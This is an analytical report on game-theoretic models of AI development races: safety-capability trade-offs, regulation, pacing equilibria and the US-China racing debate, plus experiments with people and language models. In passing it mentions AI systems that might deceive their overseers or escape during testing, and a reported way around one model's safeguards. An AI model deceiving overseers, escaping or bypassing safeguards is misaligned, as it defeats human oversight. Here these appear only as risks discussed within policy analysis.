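Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and an upper limit µ to find the average risk across many possible races. Capability and safety are on the same scale, so µ determines how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. If µ is 10, a team gains little by dropping its precautions, because differences in capability usually decide the race. If µ is close to 0, the teams are almost equally capable and take no precautions.

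The table applies the paper's formulas to four races. It shows the average risk of disaster, depending on what the teams know about capabilities.

| Race | Nobody's capability | Only their own | Everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, µ = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, µ = 1, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, µ = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, µ = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

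Larger differences in capability lower the risk in every column, while extra teams usually raise it. When every team's capability is public, extra teams raise the risk because the gap between the top two tends to shrink as the field grows, averaging µ/(*n* + 1) for *n* teams.

When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the cut does harm only if the team would have won anyway, and with *n* teams the chance of that is 1/*n*. A team with four rivals therefore has less reason to worry about its own carelessness than a team with one. The gain and the expected harm balance at a safety level of µ/(*en*), again capped at 1.

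An exception arises when each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then take risks while strong teams rely on skill, so a reckless team is likely to win only if every team is weak. Adding teams makes a reckless win less likely when capabilities vary widely. At an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 5, the formulas give a risk of 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five.

In two newer models, splitting the industry also makes it more dangerous. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts resources from safety to speed. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), each company gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. Adding companies therefore makes each one race harder, provided the industry's total hazard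 at a given pace stays the same. If every extra company adds its own hazard, each may slow down, but total risk still rises in Gan's examples.

The most surprising result is that knowing a rival's position can only make the race in the third row of the table more dangerous. Two teams that know nothing about capabilities both choose full safety. If they learn everything about capabilities before choosing, then one time in four the leader finds that it is ahead by at least 1, and it stays at full safety because it cannot go any higher. The other three times, its lead is smaller, and it cuts its safety level to match the gap.

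Information can also reduce risk, as the last row shows. A weak team that knows only its own capability will gamble, but it may stop if it learns that its rival is even weaker. When enmity is low and teams differ little in capability, it can be safer for every team's capability to be public than for each team to know only its own. Neither arrangement is ever safer than one in which teams know nobody's capability, including their own.

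Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to the model, so the team with the lower score sometimes wins. Both teams then have less reason to cut corners for a small advantage, and public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only if small leads are very likely to decide the race. Their historical examples fit this pattern but can't establish it. For example, after the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 revealed a close race, President Eisenhower gave the slow American satellite programme new priority. This is evidence of more haste, but nobody measured how much safety either side gave up.

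Luck may make a race safer in this respect, but the same paper also shows that teams take less care when the losers can cause a disaster too. Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner can cause one, whereas real rivals all run dangerous tests during the race. If the risk depends on every team's care, each team benefits less from its own care and so takes less. When teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals', maximum enmity and equal responsibility for the risk together halve any safety level that was already below the maximum.

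Publishing research findings has a different effect from revealing who is ahead. Gan models an idealised form of open source in which every company publishes its capability findings immediately, and all of them slow to the pace they would have agreed on together. Teams that are level in Armstrong and colleagues' model take no care at all, because they can still break the tie by taking risks, whereas a company in Gan's idealised case moves every rival forward along with itself. Actual releases, as Gan notes, are late and incomplete, so they don't completely remove the contest.

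### When the team behind is the bigger danger

In the Armstrong model with public capabilities, the closest race is always the most dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper about two states, reaches a different conclusion because its model lets the states wait and learn.

Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and a fixed chance of moving up a level in each period. It can wait, deploy the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying the powerful version makes the state more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster. At level 3 a state has mastered the technology and can use it safely. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −*e*, and both lose 1 if there is a disaster.

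A state at level 1 that faces a rival at level 2 has no well-understood version to fall back on. It must either wait or gamble. What it does depends on enmity multiplied by the effectiveness of its basic technology. Under the conditions of the paper's main theorem, there are three cases:

- If the product is very low, neither state deploys anything before mastering it, and there is no risk.
- At moderate values the laggard waits. If it catches up, both states deploy the weaker version, so a close race is riskier than an uneven one.
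- At high values the laggard gambles. It would be more careful if it caught up, so the uneven race is riskier.

For Alder and Birch, this means Birch is least dangerous when it is hopelessly behind, and most dangerous when it is hostile, some way behind, and just capable enough to win with a system it barely understands. Alder might then also deploy early to end the race before Birch causes a disaster. Helping Birch catch up could in principle make both of them safer, though Stafford and colleagues warn against treating this as general advice. They think reducing enmity may work better, and in their model greater enmity never lowers the risk.

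The model also shows how progress on safety can backfire. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, both states hold back their most powerful versions if deploying them carries a disaster risk above about 20 per cent. Below about 17 per cent, they deploy them at every stage. If researchers reduce that risk from 21 to 16 per cent, then with the paper's settings the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4 to about 17 per cent, because the states now take a risk they had been avoiding. Further improvements reduce the danger, since the states can't become any more reckless.

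These results describe the safest equilibrium available to the two states, so real rivals who failed to coordinate could be less safe. The main findings hold under several changes to the model, including more than two racers. They also hold if a disaster harms only the state that causes it, so even a state that would bear all the harm may not be cautious if losing the race is bad enough.

### Being caught, and when regulation helps

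*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race of many rounds in which a regulator or a customer may catch a developer cutting corners. In each round, a developer works safely or unsafely. Safe work costs money, while unsafe work is *s* times as fast (*s* here is a speed, not a safety level). The developers share a small income in each round, and whoever finishes first takes a large prize. An unsafe developer may be caught and lose that round's income, or suffer a setback that wipes out all its gains.

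Developers in this model copy whichever strategy is doing well. Some always act safely, some always act unsafely, and some begin safely and then do whatever their rival did last. Which strategy spreads depends on the length of the race.

In a short race, the prize is worth far more than the income from each round. The paper sets the prize at 10,000 and the income at 4 a round, so over 100 rounds the prize averages 100 a round. Two developers share the prize if both are safe or both are unsafe. The unsafe pair get it *s* times as fast, but each keeps its gains only with probability 1 − *p*, where *p* is the risk of a setback. Safety is therefore better for the pair if 1 > *s*(1 − *p*), which means *p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

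Even so, safety doesn't necessarily spread. If a shared prize is worth 1 and a whole prize 2, a safe developer gets 1 against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. Before allowing for speed and setbacks, an unsafe developer gets 2 against a safe rival and 1 against an unsafe one. The payoffs add up to 1 for a safe developer and 3 for an unsafe one. Speed and setbacks multiply the unsafe total by *s*(1 − *p*), so safety spreads only if 1 > 3*s*(1 − *p*), or *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

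If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, the two boundaries are at risks of 33 and 78 per cent. Above 78 per cent, developers work safely without regulation. Between the boundaries, they would all do better if they all worked safely, but they end up working unsafely, so regulation helps. Below 33 per cent, Han and colleagues conclude that enforcing safety does harm, because it slows development that is, on average, worth the risk.

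In a very long race, income from each round matters more than a distant prize, and safe developers tend to prevail. Regulation can then do harm by discouraging risks worth taking. For instance, when the risk of a setback is low and monitoring is moderate, less monitoring raises the average payoff.

Neither boundary for the short race depends on the chance of being caught. Losing an income of 4 hardly matters to a developer competing for a prize worth 100 a round, and the short-race results stay the same even if a caught developer loses its income in every later round. To work in such a race, a penalty would have to put the prize at risk.

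The claim that regulation can do harm depends on whose welfare counts. Han and colleagues measure the developers' average payoff. They also test a version in which the setback hits every participant, but neither version counts harm to people outside the race. Regulation can therefore be judged harmful by this measure even when the chance of disaster is 30 per cent. The measure may be reasonable for a race to launch a new app, where the worst outcome is a failed company, but it is a poor guide when a catastrophe could kill people outside the race.

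*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) uses a later version of the model that connects developers through networks. Unsafe work becomes less common when a few developers have many connections and most have few, and regulators may be able to influence the whole population through a well-connected minority. However, the simulations use populations of 100 or more, so the result may not apply to a race among a handful of leading companies. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tests a related game in the laboratory.

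### Does care really cost speed?

The Armstrong, Stafford and Han models all assume that care slows a developer down or weakens what it can deploy. Newer work often makes the same assumption. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a country that races gives up some safety for a speed advantage, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls the delay from safety testing an "alignment tax".

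Safety work probably slows developers down, because tests take time and a computer that is running safety experiments can't train a stronger model at the same moment. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* also cites safety researchers who left leading companies in 2024 and said that commercial deadlines were taking priority. Their departures suggest that safety and deadlines conflicted, but don't show how much time proper safety work would have taken.

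The opposing view is that safety work can help a developer compete. A commenter in *ai arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the Armstrong model, argued that teams need some safety to be effective in the real world. Customers want a system that follows instructions and doesn't leak their data, and a serious failure can delay a developer longer than the tests that would have caught it. The June shutdown of Claude Fable 5 may be an example, since a reported way around its safeguards kept the model off the market for more than two weeks. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers people prefer, grew partly out of safety research and helped turn language models into popular products.

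A small change to the Armstrong model shows how much this matters. Let *k* be the speed a team gives up for full safety, so that its score is capability minus *k* × *s*. In the original model, *k* is 1. Birch must now cut its safety by more than Δ/*k* to overtake Alder. The same reasoning as before gives Alder a safety level of Δ/(*ke*), capped at 1.

With a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, halving *k*, the amount that care slows a team, cuts the risk of disaster from 70 to 40 per cent. The risk disappears once *k* falls to 0.3. If care doesn't slow a team, or makes it faster, every team chooses full safety whatever its rivals do, and the risk no longer depends on enmity, the number of teams or how much information they have.

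More realistically, some care doesn't slow a team down and the rest does. Suppose safety has no effect on speed up to a level of 0.4 and slows a team by the full amount beyond that. Birch can't go any faster by dropping below 0.4, so Alder can set its safety 0.3 higher, at 0.7, and still win. The risk of disaster is then 30 per cent, compared with 70 per cent in the original model. In a dead heat both teams choose 0.4, and the risk is 60 per cent, whereas disaster was certain in the original model. Teams therefore have no reason to drop below the level of care that doesn't slow them down, but competition still removes much of the care above it.

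The dispute is therefore about whether the care that customers reward also prevents catastrophes. Some of it probably does, since a model that reliably follows instructions is easier to sell and to correct. Buyers notice frequent failures, but they can't easily tell whether a model has a small chance of deceiving its overseers, and they have little reason to pay a developer to reduce a risk that everyone shares. Developers have the strongest commercial reasons to prevent failures that happen often, become public quickly and mainly harm the company responsible.

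Han and colleagues acknowledge that unsafe work, once discovered, could also delay the final prize, but their model leaves out this delay. If the delay hits only the careless developer, that developer has a reason to take care. If a scandal brings restrictions on the whole industry, the developer that caused it loses time but keeps its place in the race, so the deterrent is much weaker.

Reducing how much care slows developers down helps less in the Han model than in the Armstrong model, because in the Han model the faster developer takes the whole prize however small its advantage. If unsafe work is only 1 per cent faster, developers still act unsafely against their common interest when the risk of a setback is between about 1 per cent and 67 per cent. The problem would disappear only if care did not slow them down at all.

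Cheap safety work may also encourage a developer to deploy a more powerful system, as in Stafford and colleagues' example of safety progress backfiring. Techniques that made language models useful enough to sell also gave companies more reason to compete over them.

Even if safety work required no sacrifice from developers, a race might not be safe, because haste can be dangerous in itself. In Gan's main analysis, companies keep their safety effort fixed and choose how fast to pursue capability research, which takes computing power away from their customers. Racing is still dangerous because companies reach each new level of capability before safety research has caught up.

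Gan's example assumes a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe if three companies race at full speed. Requiring each to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, up from 5 per cent, lowers the chance to 54 per cent. A common limit on the pace of research lowers it to 4 per cent. These numbers are not forecasts, because the starting figure is borrowed from a scenario, but they show why a developer that never skips a test could still be moving too fast. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) also treats speed as the main choice, and in its model rivals sometimes hold back together.

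## When fear of disaster is enough to slow rivals down

Rival developers may hold back if they fear the same disaster. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, works out when two profit-seeking firms would hold back without a government forcing them to. In another recent model, rivals race however terrible the disaster would be. The two models make different assumptions about what the rival will do, and so do the people who argue about whether the United States should race China.

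### Two firms and a safety threshold

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. A firm's capability is its speed added up over time, so one unit is a year's work at full speed. Safety also advances, at a fixed rate *g* between 0 and 1 that the firms can't change. This rate represents progress in safety research and in the readiness of institutions.

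No disaster can happen while the more capable firm is at or below the safety threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster can happen at any time, and the yearly rate of disaster (the hazard) can rise as capability gets further ahead of safety. A pause doesn't remove the danger immediately, because existing systems stay risky until safety catches up. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

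Until then, a firm's profit grows at a rate α as it adds to its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β as its rival adds to its own. If both race, each firm's profit grows by α − β a year. If both keep exactly to the speed of safety, which the paper calls pacing, each firm's profit grows by only *g*(α − β) a year, but without risk.

The paper compares two patterns of behaviour. In one, both firms always race. In the other, a firm that is behind races to catch up, a leader may slow down and let it, and firms that are level on the threshold pace together. If the hazard is the same at every distance above the threshold, the results are as follows:

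- When the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not.
- When it is between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, both patterns are equilibria.
- When it is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

The lower limit exists because a firm that starts level with its rival can always get at least the value of a joint race by racing. It sets the frontier itself, so it faces the same risk as in a joint race. It earns at least as much because its rival can be no further ahead than in that race. If joint racing is worth more than pacing, one of the firms will defect.

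The upper limit comes from the case of a leader whose rival will never slow down. If the leader paces until the rival catches up, it has a short period without risk but gives up growth worth (1 − *g*)α a year. Above the upper limit, pacing is worthwhile even in this case.

### A case with a constant hazard

If *g* is 0.4, α is 0.5 and β is 0.3, profits grow by 20 per cent a year when both firms race and by 8 per cent when both pace. Racing adds 12 percentage points of growth, so pacing is more profitable once the hazard reaches 12 per cent a year, or roughly an 11 per cent chance of disaster within a year.

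When the hazard reaches 12 per cent, pacing also becomes an equilibrium, but racing remains one until the hazard passes 30 per cent. If the leader paces while its rival races, its profit shrinks by 10 per cent a year instead of growing by 20, a difference of 30 percentage points. Between 12 and 30 per cent, both firms would prefer that they both pace, but they may race forever because each expects the other to race.

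The table uses the paper's formulas with a discount rate of 30 per cent (the model requires a rate above 20 per cent here). The values are multiples of a firm's current yearly profit.

| Hazard per year | Both race | Both pace | Possible equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.7 | 4.5 | Racing |
| 15% | 4.0 | 4.5 | Either |
| 20% | 3.3 | 4.5 | Either |
| 35% | 2.2 | 4.5 | Pacing |

A leader that slows down alone sometimes loses little. In one of the paper's examples, with different numbers, a leader that is slightly ahead and slows while its rival keeps racing ends up only about 1.5 per cent worse off than if it had raced. If the rival had responded by pacing, the same slowdown would have led to permanent safety. The leader races because it expects its rival to keep racing.

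The longer rivals race, the harder it becomes for them to pause. At a hazard of 20 per cent, two evenly matched firms above the threshold will pause only if safety can catch up within about 1.3 years. After about ten months of joint racing, catching up would take longer than that. The firms then carry on, because if they waited they would lose too much growth and be exposed to the danger for too long.

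The hazard must also be higher before fast-growing firms will slow down. If joint racing doubled profits every year, the hazard would have to reach about 42 per cent before pacing became more profitable. The model suits such growth poorly, because it requires a discount rate higher than the growth rate, but it could help explain why a booming industry might ignore a risk that would deter a mature one. However, the firms in the model care only about lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else.

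Cooperation between the firms isn't always safe for others, either. In the worked case, at a hazard of 15 per cent, both firms can earn more by taking turns to develop above the safety threshold than by pacing. A cartel might therefore choose to run a risk of disaster that it could avoid entirely.

### Why secrecy makes restraint harder

Developers usually have stronger AI systems in-house than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh add this to the model by assuming that new capability stays hidden for a fixed period before deployment. Each firm paces as long as it sees the other pacing, and races forever once it sees a breach. The longer the hidden period, the bigger the lead a cheating firm can build before its rival responds.

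With the numbers above, pacing is possible with up to about three months of secrecy at a hazard of 13 per cent, nine months at 15 per cent and 28 months at 20 per cent. Below 12 per cent it is impossible even with no secrecy, and at 30 per cent or more it is possible however long the secrecy lasts. But joint racing is now also possible at every hazard, under the looser definition of equilibrium that the paper uses for this case.

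Firms could therefore gain by letting outsiders track their internal progress. The paper suggests embedding evaluators in the company, such as staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Such information could make a race more dangerous in the Armstrong model, where teams choose their safety level only once. But firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to each other's moves, and information lets them punish a breach.

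This version of the model also assumes that a hidden system is harmless until its owner deploys it. This assumption is doubtful for systems that might escape or do damage during testing, because secrecy would then hide the danger as well as the cheating.

### A race that no disaster can stop

David Tan reaches the opposite conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first circulated in December 2025. Two players can deploy a powerful AI, and the first to do so takes the whole prize. The AI is worth *V* if it is safe, which happens with probability π, and deploying it costs *I*. An unsafe AI costs each player *D*, whoever deployed it. The expected payoffs are

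leader: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

follower: −(1 − π)*D*.

The expected loss from disaster is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever π*V* is greater than *I*, however large the disaster.

Suppose π is 0.8, *V* is 20, *I* is 8 and *D* is 100. The leader's expected payoff is −12 and the follower's is −20. Both expect a loss, but each would rather be the leader. If the disaster were ten times as bad, the expected payoffs would be −192 and −200, and leading would still be better by 8.

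Tan's "suicide region" is the range of prizes at which players deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. With these numbers, it runs from 10 to 35, or from 10 to 260 with the larger disaster. A planner who counted both players' losses would wait until the prize was worth 60, even with the smaller disaster.

Fear can even speed up the race if each player thinks its own AI is safer, though at least one of them must be wrong. Suppose a player puts its own chance of success at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.6. Following now means a 40 per cent chance of disaster instead of 20, so the advantage of leading rises from 8 to 28, or to 208 if *D* is 1,000. Tan sees this reasoning in Amodei's wish to keep Anthropic in front and in Musk's decision to found xAI as a corrective to its rivals.

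Tan proposes either making the leader liable for deploying without independent safety certification or having it share the prize with the follower. To make the leader as careful as the planner, the liability would have to be twice the cost of the disaster, and he admits that nobody could post that much collateral. Sharing looks more practical. In the example, the follower would need about 42 per cent of the prize.

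### The assumption that separates the two models

In Tan's model, a player that waits doesn't prevent the disaster, because the rival deploys instead. Comparing his model with RAND's game, Tan writes that the rival's acceleration is "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred".

Changing that assumption makes the size of the disaster matter again. Suppose Birch will wait as long as Alder does, and both get 0 while they wait. Alder then compares 0 with the payoff from deploying, 8 − 0.2*D*. It deploys if *D* is below 40 and waits if *D* is higher. At the original value of 100, both wait.

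The winner-takes-all prize alone can't explain the disagreement. The stag hunt described at the start of this report also has a winner and a loser, yet mutual restraint is one of its equilibria. The models don't conflict when the rival is certain to race. If two equally advanced firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model are racing and one slows down, the other still sets the frontier, so the risk stays the same. Tan's race resembles this racing equilibrium, but Tan's model offers no way out of it.

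Each assumption probably fits a different stage of the race. Over several years, rivals can watch each other and respond, so it makes little sense to treat their behaviour as fixed. A player that believes its rival will deploy next week is closer to Tan's situation. Tan expects monitoring to calm the early part of a race, when it can show that a rival is far from deploying. Near the end, monitoring may increase the tension, because a laggard that sees it is about to lose may rush out an unsafe system.

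The models also differ on what a smaller disaster would do. Tan expects it to change little, because the prize would be as large as before. In Fudenberg and Koh's worked example, an accident that raised the firms' estimate of the hazard from 10 to 15 per cent would make pacing possible, but each firm would still have to believe that the other was going to pace itself.

### The case for racing

Many American politicians talk as if they were in Tan's game. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI at least as capable as the best humans at all mental work. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The company leaders who endorsed pacing in September sound more like firms in Fudenberg and Koh's middle region, each willing to slow down if the others do.

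*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the argument for racing before criticizing it. The argument assumes that AGI is feasible soon, and that whoever controls it while rivals don't will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the world. It also assumes that a country's security depends on who develops AGI first, and that some rival is racing or soon will be. If all this is true, a country that holds back may be letting an authoritarian state decide its future.

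Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essays advocated racing, argued that a country well ahead could use part of its lead to make AI safe. Fudenberg and Koh's model partly supports this, because only a firm that is ahead can lower the risk by slowing down on its own. With *g* at 0.4, a three-month lead would let a firm keep to the speed of safety for five months before a racing rival caught up.

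If a rival won't stop, not racing may leave the world just as dangerous, with a worse winner. The winner could also set the terms. Aschenbrenner expected Washington to negotiate from strength and then oversee an international safety regime. Supporters of racing add that safety researchers need the most capable models, to study and to help with the research, so slowing AI development would slow safety work too.

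### The case against racing

A lead in AI improves safety only if the leader uses it for that purpose. Rendall and colleagues point out that Aschenbrenner took for granted that Washington would care about a safety regime, but the Trump administration has shown little interest in whether superintelligence would be aligned. He also seemed to assume that China would neither start a preventive war nor refuse the American terms. An American monopoly could also be dangerous because it might help a dictator at home.

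Even if safety research needs the best models, researchers also need enough time with each one. If racing doubles the speed of development, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue, a new model replaces each old one in half the time, so researchers get less done before the next level of capability arrives. Much of their work also consists of tests for dangerous behaviour, which are of little use if a developer is under too much competitive pressure to stop when a model fails them.

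Technical success would leave other dangers in place. A government could misuse an obedient AI, and a frightened rival could attack before the AI was ready. Laws, treaties and public debate might reduce these risks, but they take time, and faster computers don't speed them up much. I think this is the strongest part of the case against racing, because it holds even if the technical optimists are right.

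Winning the race may also be worth less than it seems. There may be no single step in AI capability that lets a country dominate a rival one step behind. Dominance might require a very large lead, which rivals can shorten by copying, theft or sabotage. A rapid cycle of AI improving AI could produce such a lead, but it would also make it more likely that nobody controlled the result, and a country gains no strategic advantage from AI it can't control.

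Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise their argument in payoff tables. The figures below are what one country gets in each case, and are meant only to show which outcomes are better than others.

| View of the race | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting its dangers | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting a decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
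| After adding gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma and the bottom row is a stag hunt, but the first two objections alone don't turn one into the other. In the third row, racing is as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. Only the gains from cooperation, such as shared safety research and agreed rules that each side can verify, make holding back the better choice when the rival holds back. Anyone who thinks such cooperation is unrealistic can accept most of the criticisms and still want to race.

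Even in the bottom row, racing is the better reply to a rival that races. If those numbers were exact, a country should hold back only if it thought its rival was less than two-thirds likely to race. The paper leaves open what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, but suggests that extinction could be much worse than a rival's victory, in which case restraint might be right even then. Its main answer is that no rival is certain to race, and that a country that races makes its rival more likely to do the same.

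### Is China racing to superintelligence?

The evidence that China isn't racing is mostly the absence of signs that would be expected in a race. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum saw relatively little government investment in the most advanced AI. Researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and developers published the weights of many leading models, which they would be unlikely to do in a race between states. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, who found no support in public statements or investment evidence for the idea that China is racing.

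Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, share these doubts. They note that much of the lobbying about a Chinese threat comes from American technology companies, and compare it to earlier cases in which groups that stood to gain from competition exaggerated foreign dangers. They also doubt that Washington is racing consistently, since it has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips and allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200 to China.

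This is reasonable evidence against a large, open national effort, but weaker evidence against a secret one. Rendall and colleagues partly concede this by limiting their claim to China's public behaviour. Publishing weights could also suit a country that is behind and wants to erode the leader's advantage. And China might not need to race if it could steal the leading models. Rendall and colleagues also cite an October 2025 news report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence.

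Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use "racing" only for an actor whose main aim is to reach AGI before others, but the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model race for ordinary profit, not dominance. American companies could be in that second kind of race with each other regardless of China's intentions, so evidence about China can weaken the case for a national race without showing that the companies would slow down.

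Safety research may be worth sharing even with a rival that can't be trusted, because no state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues note that during the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. If shared research raised *g* from 0.4 to 0.7 in the worked case, the two limits would fall from 12 and 30 per cent to 6 and 15 per cent, so racing would no longer be an equilibrium at a hazard of 20 per cent. Stafford and colleagues' result is a reason for some caution, since in their model safer technology could lead states to take risks they had been avoiding.

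## How people and language models behave in simulated races

Whether developers hold back depends on how they respond to each other, and the theoretical models described so far are based on assumptions about those responses. Researchers have begun to test such assumptions by putting people, and more recently language models, in simulated races. Other groups run tabletop games in which players act as governments and AI companies.

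### A race between strangers for £2

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired strangers online and asked each to run a company in a race for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps, without seeing the other's choice. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

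Unsafe moves also earned more points in each round. Two safe players earned 1 point each, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If only one player moved unsafely, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. At the end of the race, the winner, but not the loser, risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in it. The chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, for a winner who had always moved unsafely, and half that for a winner who had made half as many unsafe moves.

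The table gives the average points for players who make the same move in every round.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

With a maximum risk of 10 per cent, unsafe play is better whatever the rival does. At 60 and 90 per cent, the payoffs form a stag hunt, so a player does best by matching the rival. But real players can change their moves between rounds, and a single unsafe move beats a rival who is always safe. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60 per cent, that move carries a risk of less than 7 per cent and doubles the player's prize.

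Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60. They also expected a person's general appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict unsafe play. The data supported neither prediction. After the first round, people chose the unsafe move 56 per cent of the time at both levels of risk, even though two players who always chose it at 90 per cent could expect 7 points instead of 59.

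The researchers then added the 10 per cent group, which played unsafely 64 per cent of the time. This is only weak evidence that people respond to risk, because the group was recruited later and 69 per cent of it was South African, compared with 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group and 43 per cent of the 90 per cent group. The difference in unsafe play is no longer statistically significant in regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and appetite for risk.

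### Copying a rival and falling behind

The clearest pattern was that people copied their rivals. The main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. In the fullest one, if a player's own last move had been safe, a rival's unsafe move in the previous round multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.8 (coefficient 0.607). That would raise an even chance of moving unsafely to about 65 per cent.

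This pattern holds in every version of the main regressions that includes the rival's last move. The evidence is weaker in the preregistered regression, which allows each pair its own general level of unsafe play. The coefficient there is 0.282 and narrowly misses significance at the 5 per cent level (p = 0.057).

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Fernández Domingos and Han found the effect of falling behind by exploring the data after their predictions had failed, and the result depends on how they set up the regression. In the fullest version, each step of lead cuts the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter, which is just significant (p = 0.048). If the regression leaves out the player's first move, the effect is smaller and no longer significant (p = 0.113). In simpler versions, which assume that position has the same effect after any pair of moves, players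 who are ahead appear slightly more likely to make unsafe moves.

Even in the fullest version, the estimate of a quarter applies only when both players' last moves were safe. For a player who has just moved unsafely, the coefficients add up to a small effect in the opposite direction. Position is also hard to separate from habit, because a player can get ahead in this game only by making more unsafe moves than the rival.

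The experiment reasonably supports the idea that carelessness spreads between competitors. It gives little support to the idea that competitors who are behind take more risks, as they sometimes do in Stafford and colleagues' model. Copying can also spread restraint, so people who copy each other could end up in either joint racing or joint pacing, the two patterns in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

The experiment can't show how much of the unsafe play resulted from competition, because every participant had a rival. Unsafe moves earned more points in each round even when both players made them, so some people may have chosen them for that reason and given little thought to the race.

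### When losing is a form of insurance

In this experiment, the risk of a setback was private and fell only on a winner or players who tied. This gave players a reason to stay behind that developers facing a shared catastrophe would not have.

Suppose the maximum risk is 90 per cent and the rival always moves unsafely. A player who moves safely once and unsafely from then on stays half a step behind, never faces the setback, and earns about 17 points over nine rounds. Drawing level by always moving unsafely is worth only about 7. If instead a single disaster, with the same 90 per cent chance, wiped out both players' earnings, staying behind would be worth less than 2 points and drawing level would still be worth about 7.

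Selfish players might therefore race harder under a shared risk because, as in Tan's model, waiting no longer protects them. But people might take more care if their own mistake could ruin someone else. The experiment tested neither possibility, and Fernández Domingos and Han list its focus on private risk among its limitations.

The participants also differed from the people who run AI companies and governments. They were 28 years old on average, had a few pounds at stake, could not talk to their rivals, and had two minutes for each decision. A company's directors can take months, negotiate in public and ask lawyers about their liability. These differences don't make copying less plausible among companies, but we can infer almost nothing about the size of the effect in the AI industry from its size in the experiment.

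### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the same game. Each model played 30 races against a copy of itself. Five were small, cheap versions of their makers' models, and the other two were Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

In the first five rounds, people made unsafe moves 56 per cent of the time. GPT-5-nano did so 17 per cent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 per cent, Claude Opus 5 33 per cent and GPT-5.4-nano 54 per cent. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent.

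The models also differed in how they responded to risk. The table shows the share of unsafe moves at each maximum risk for people and for the five smaller models. The figures for people leave out the first round.

| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
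| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
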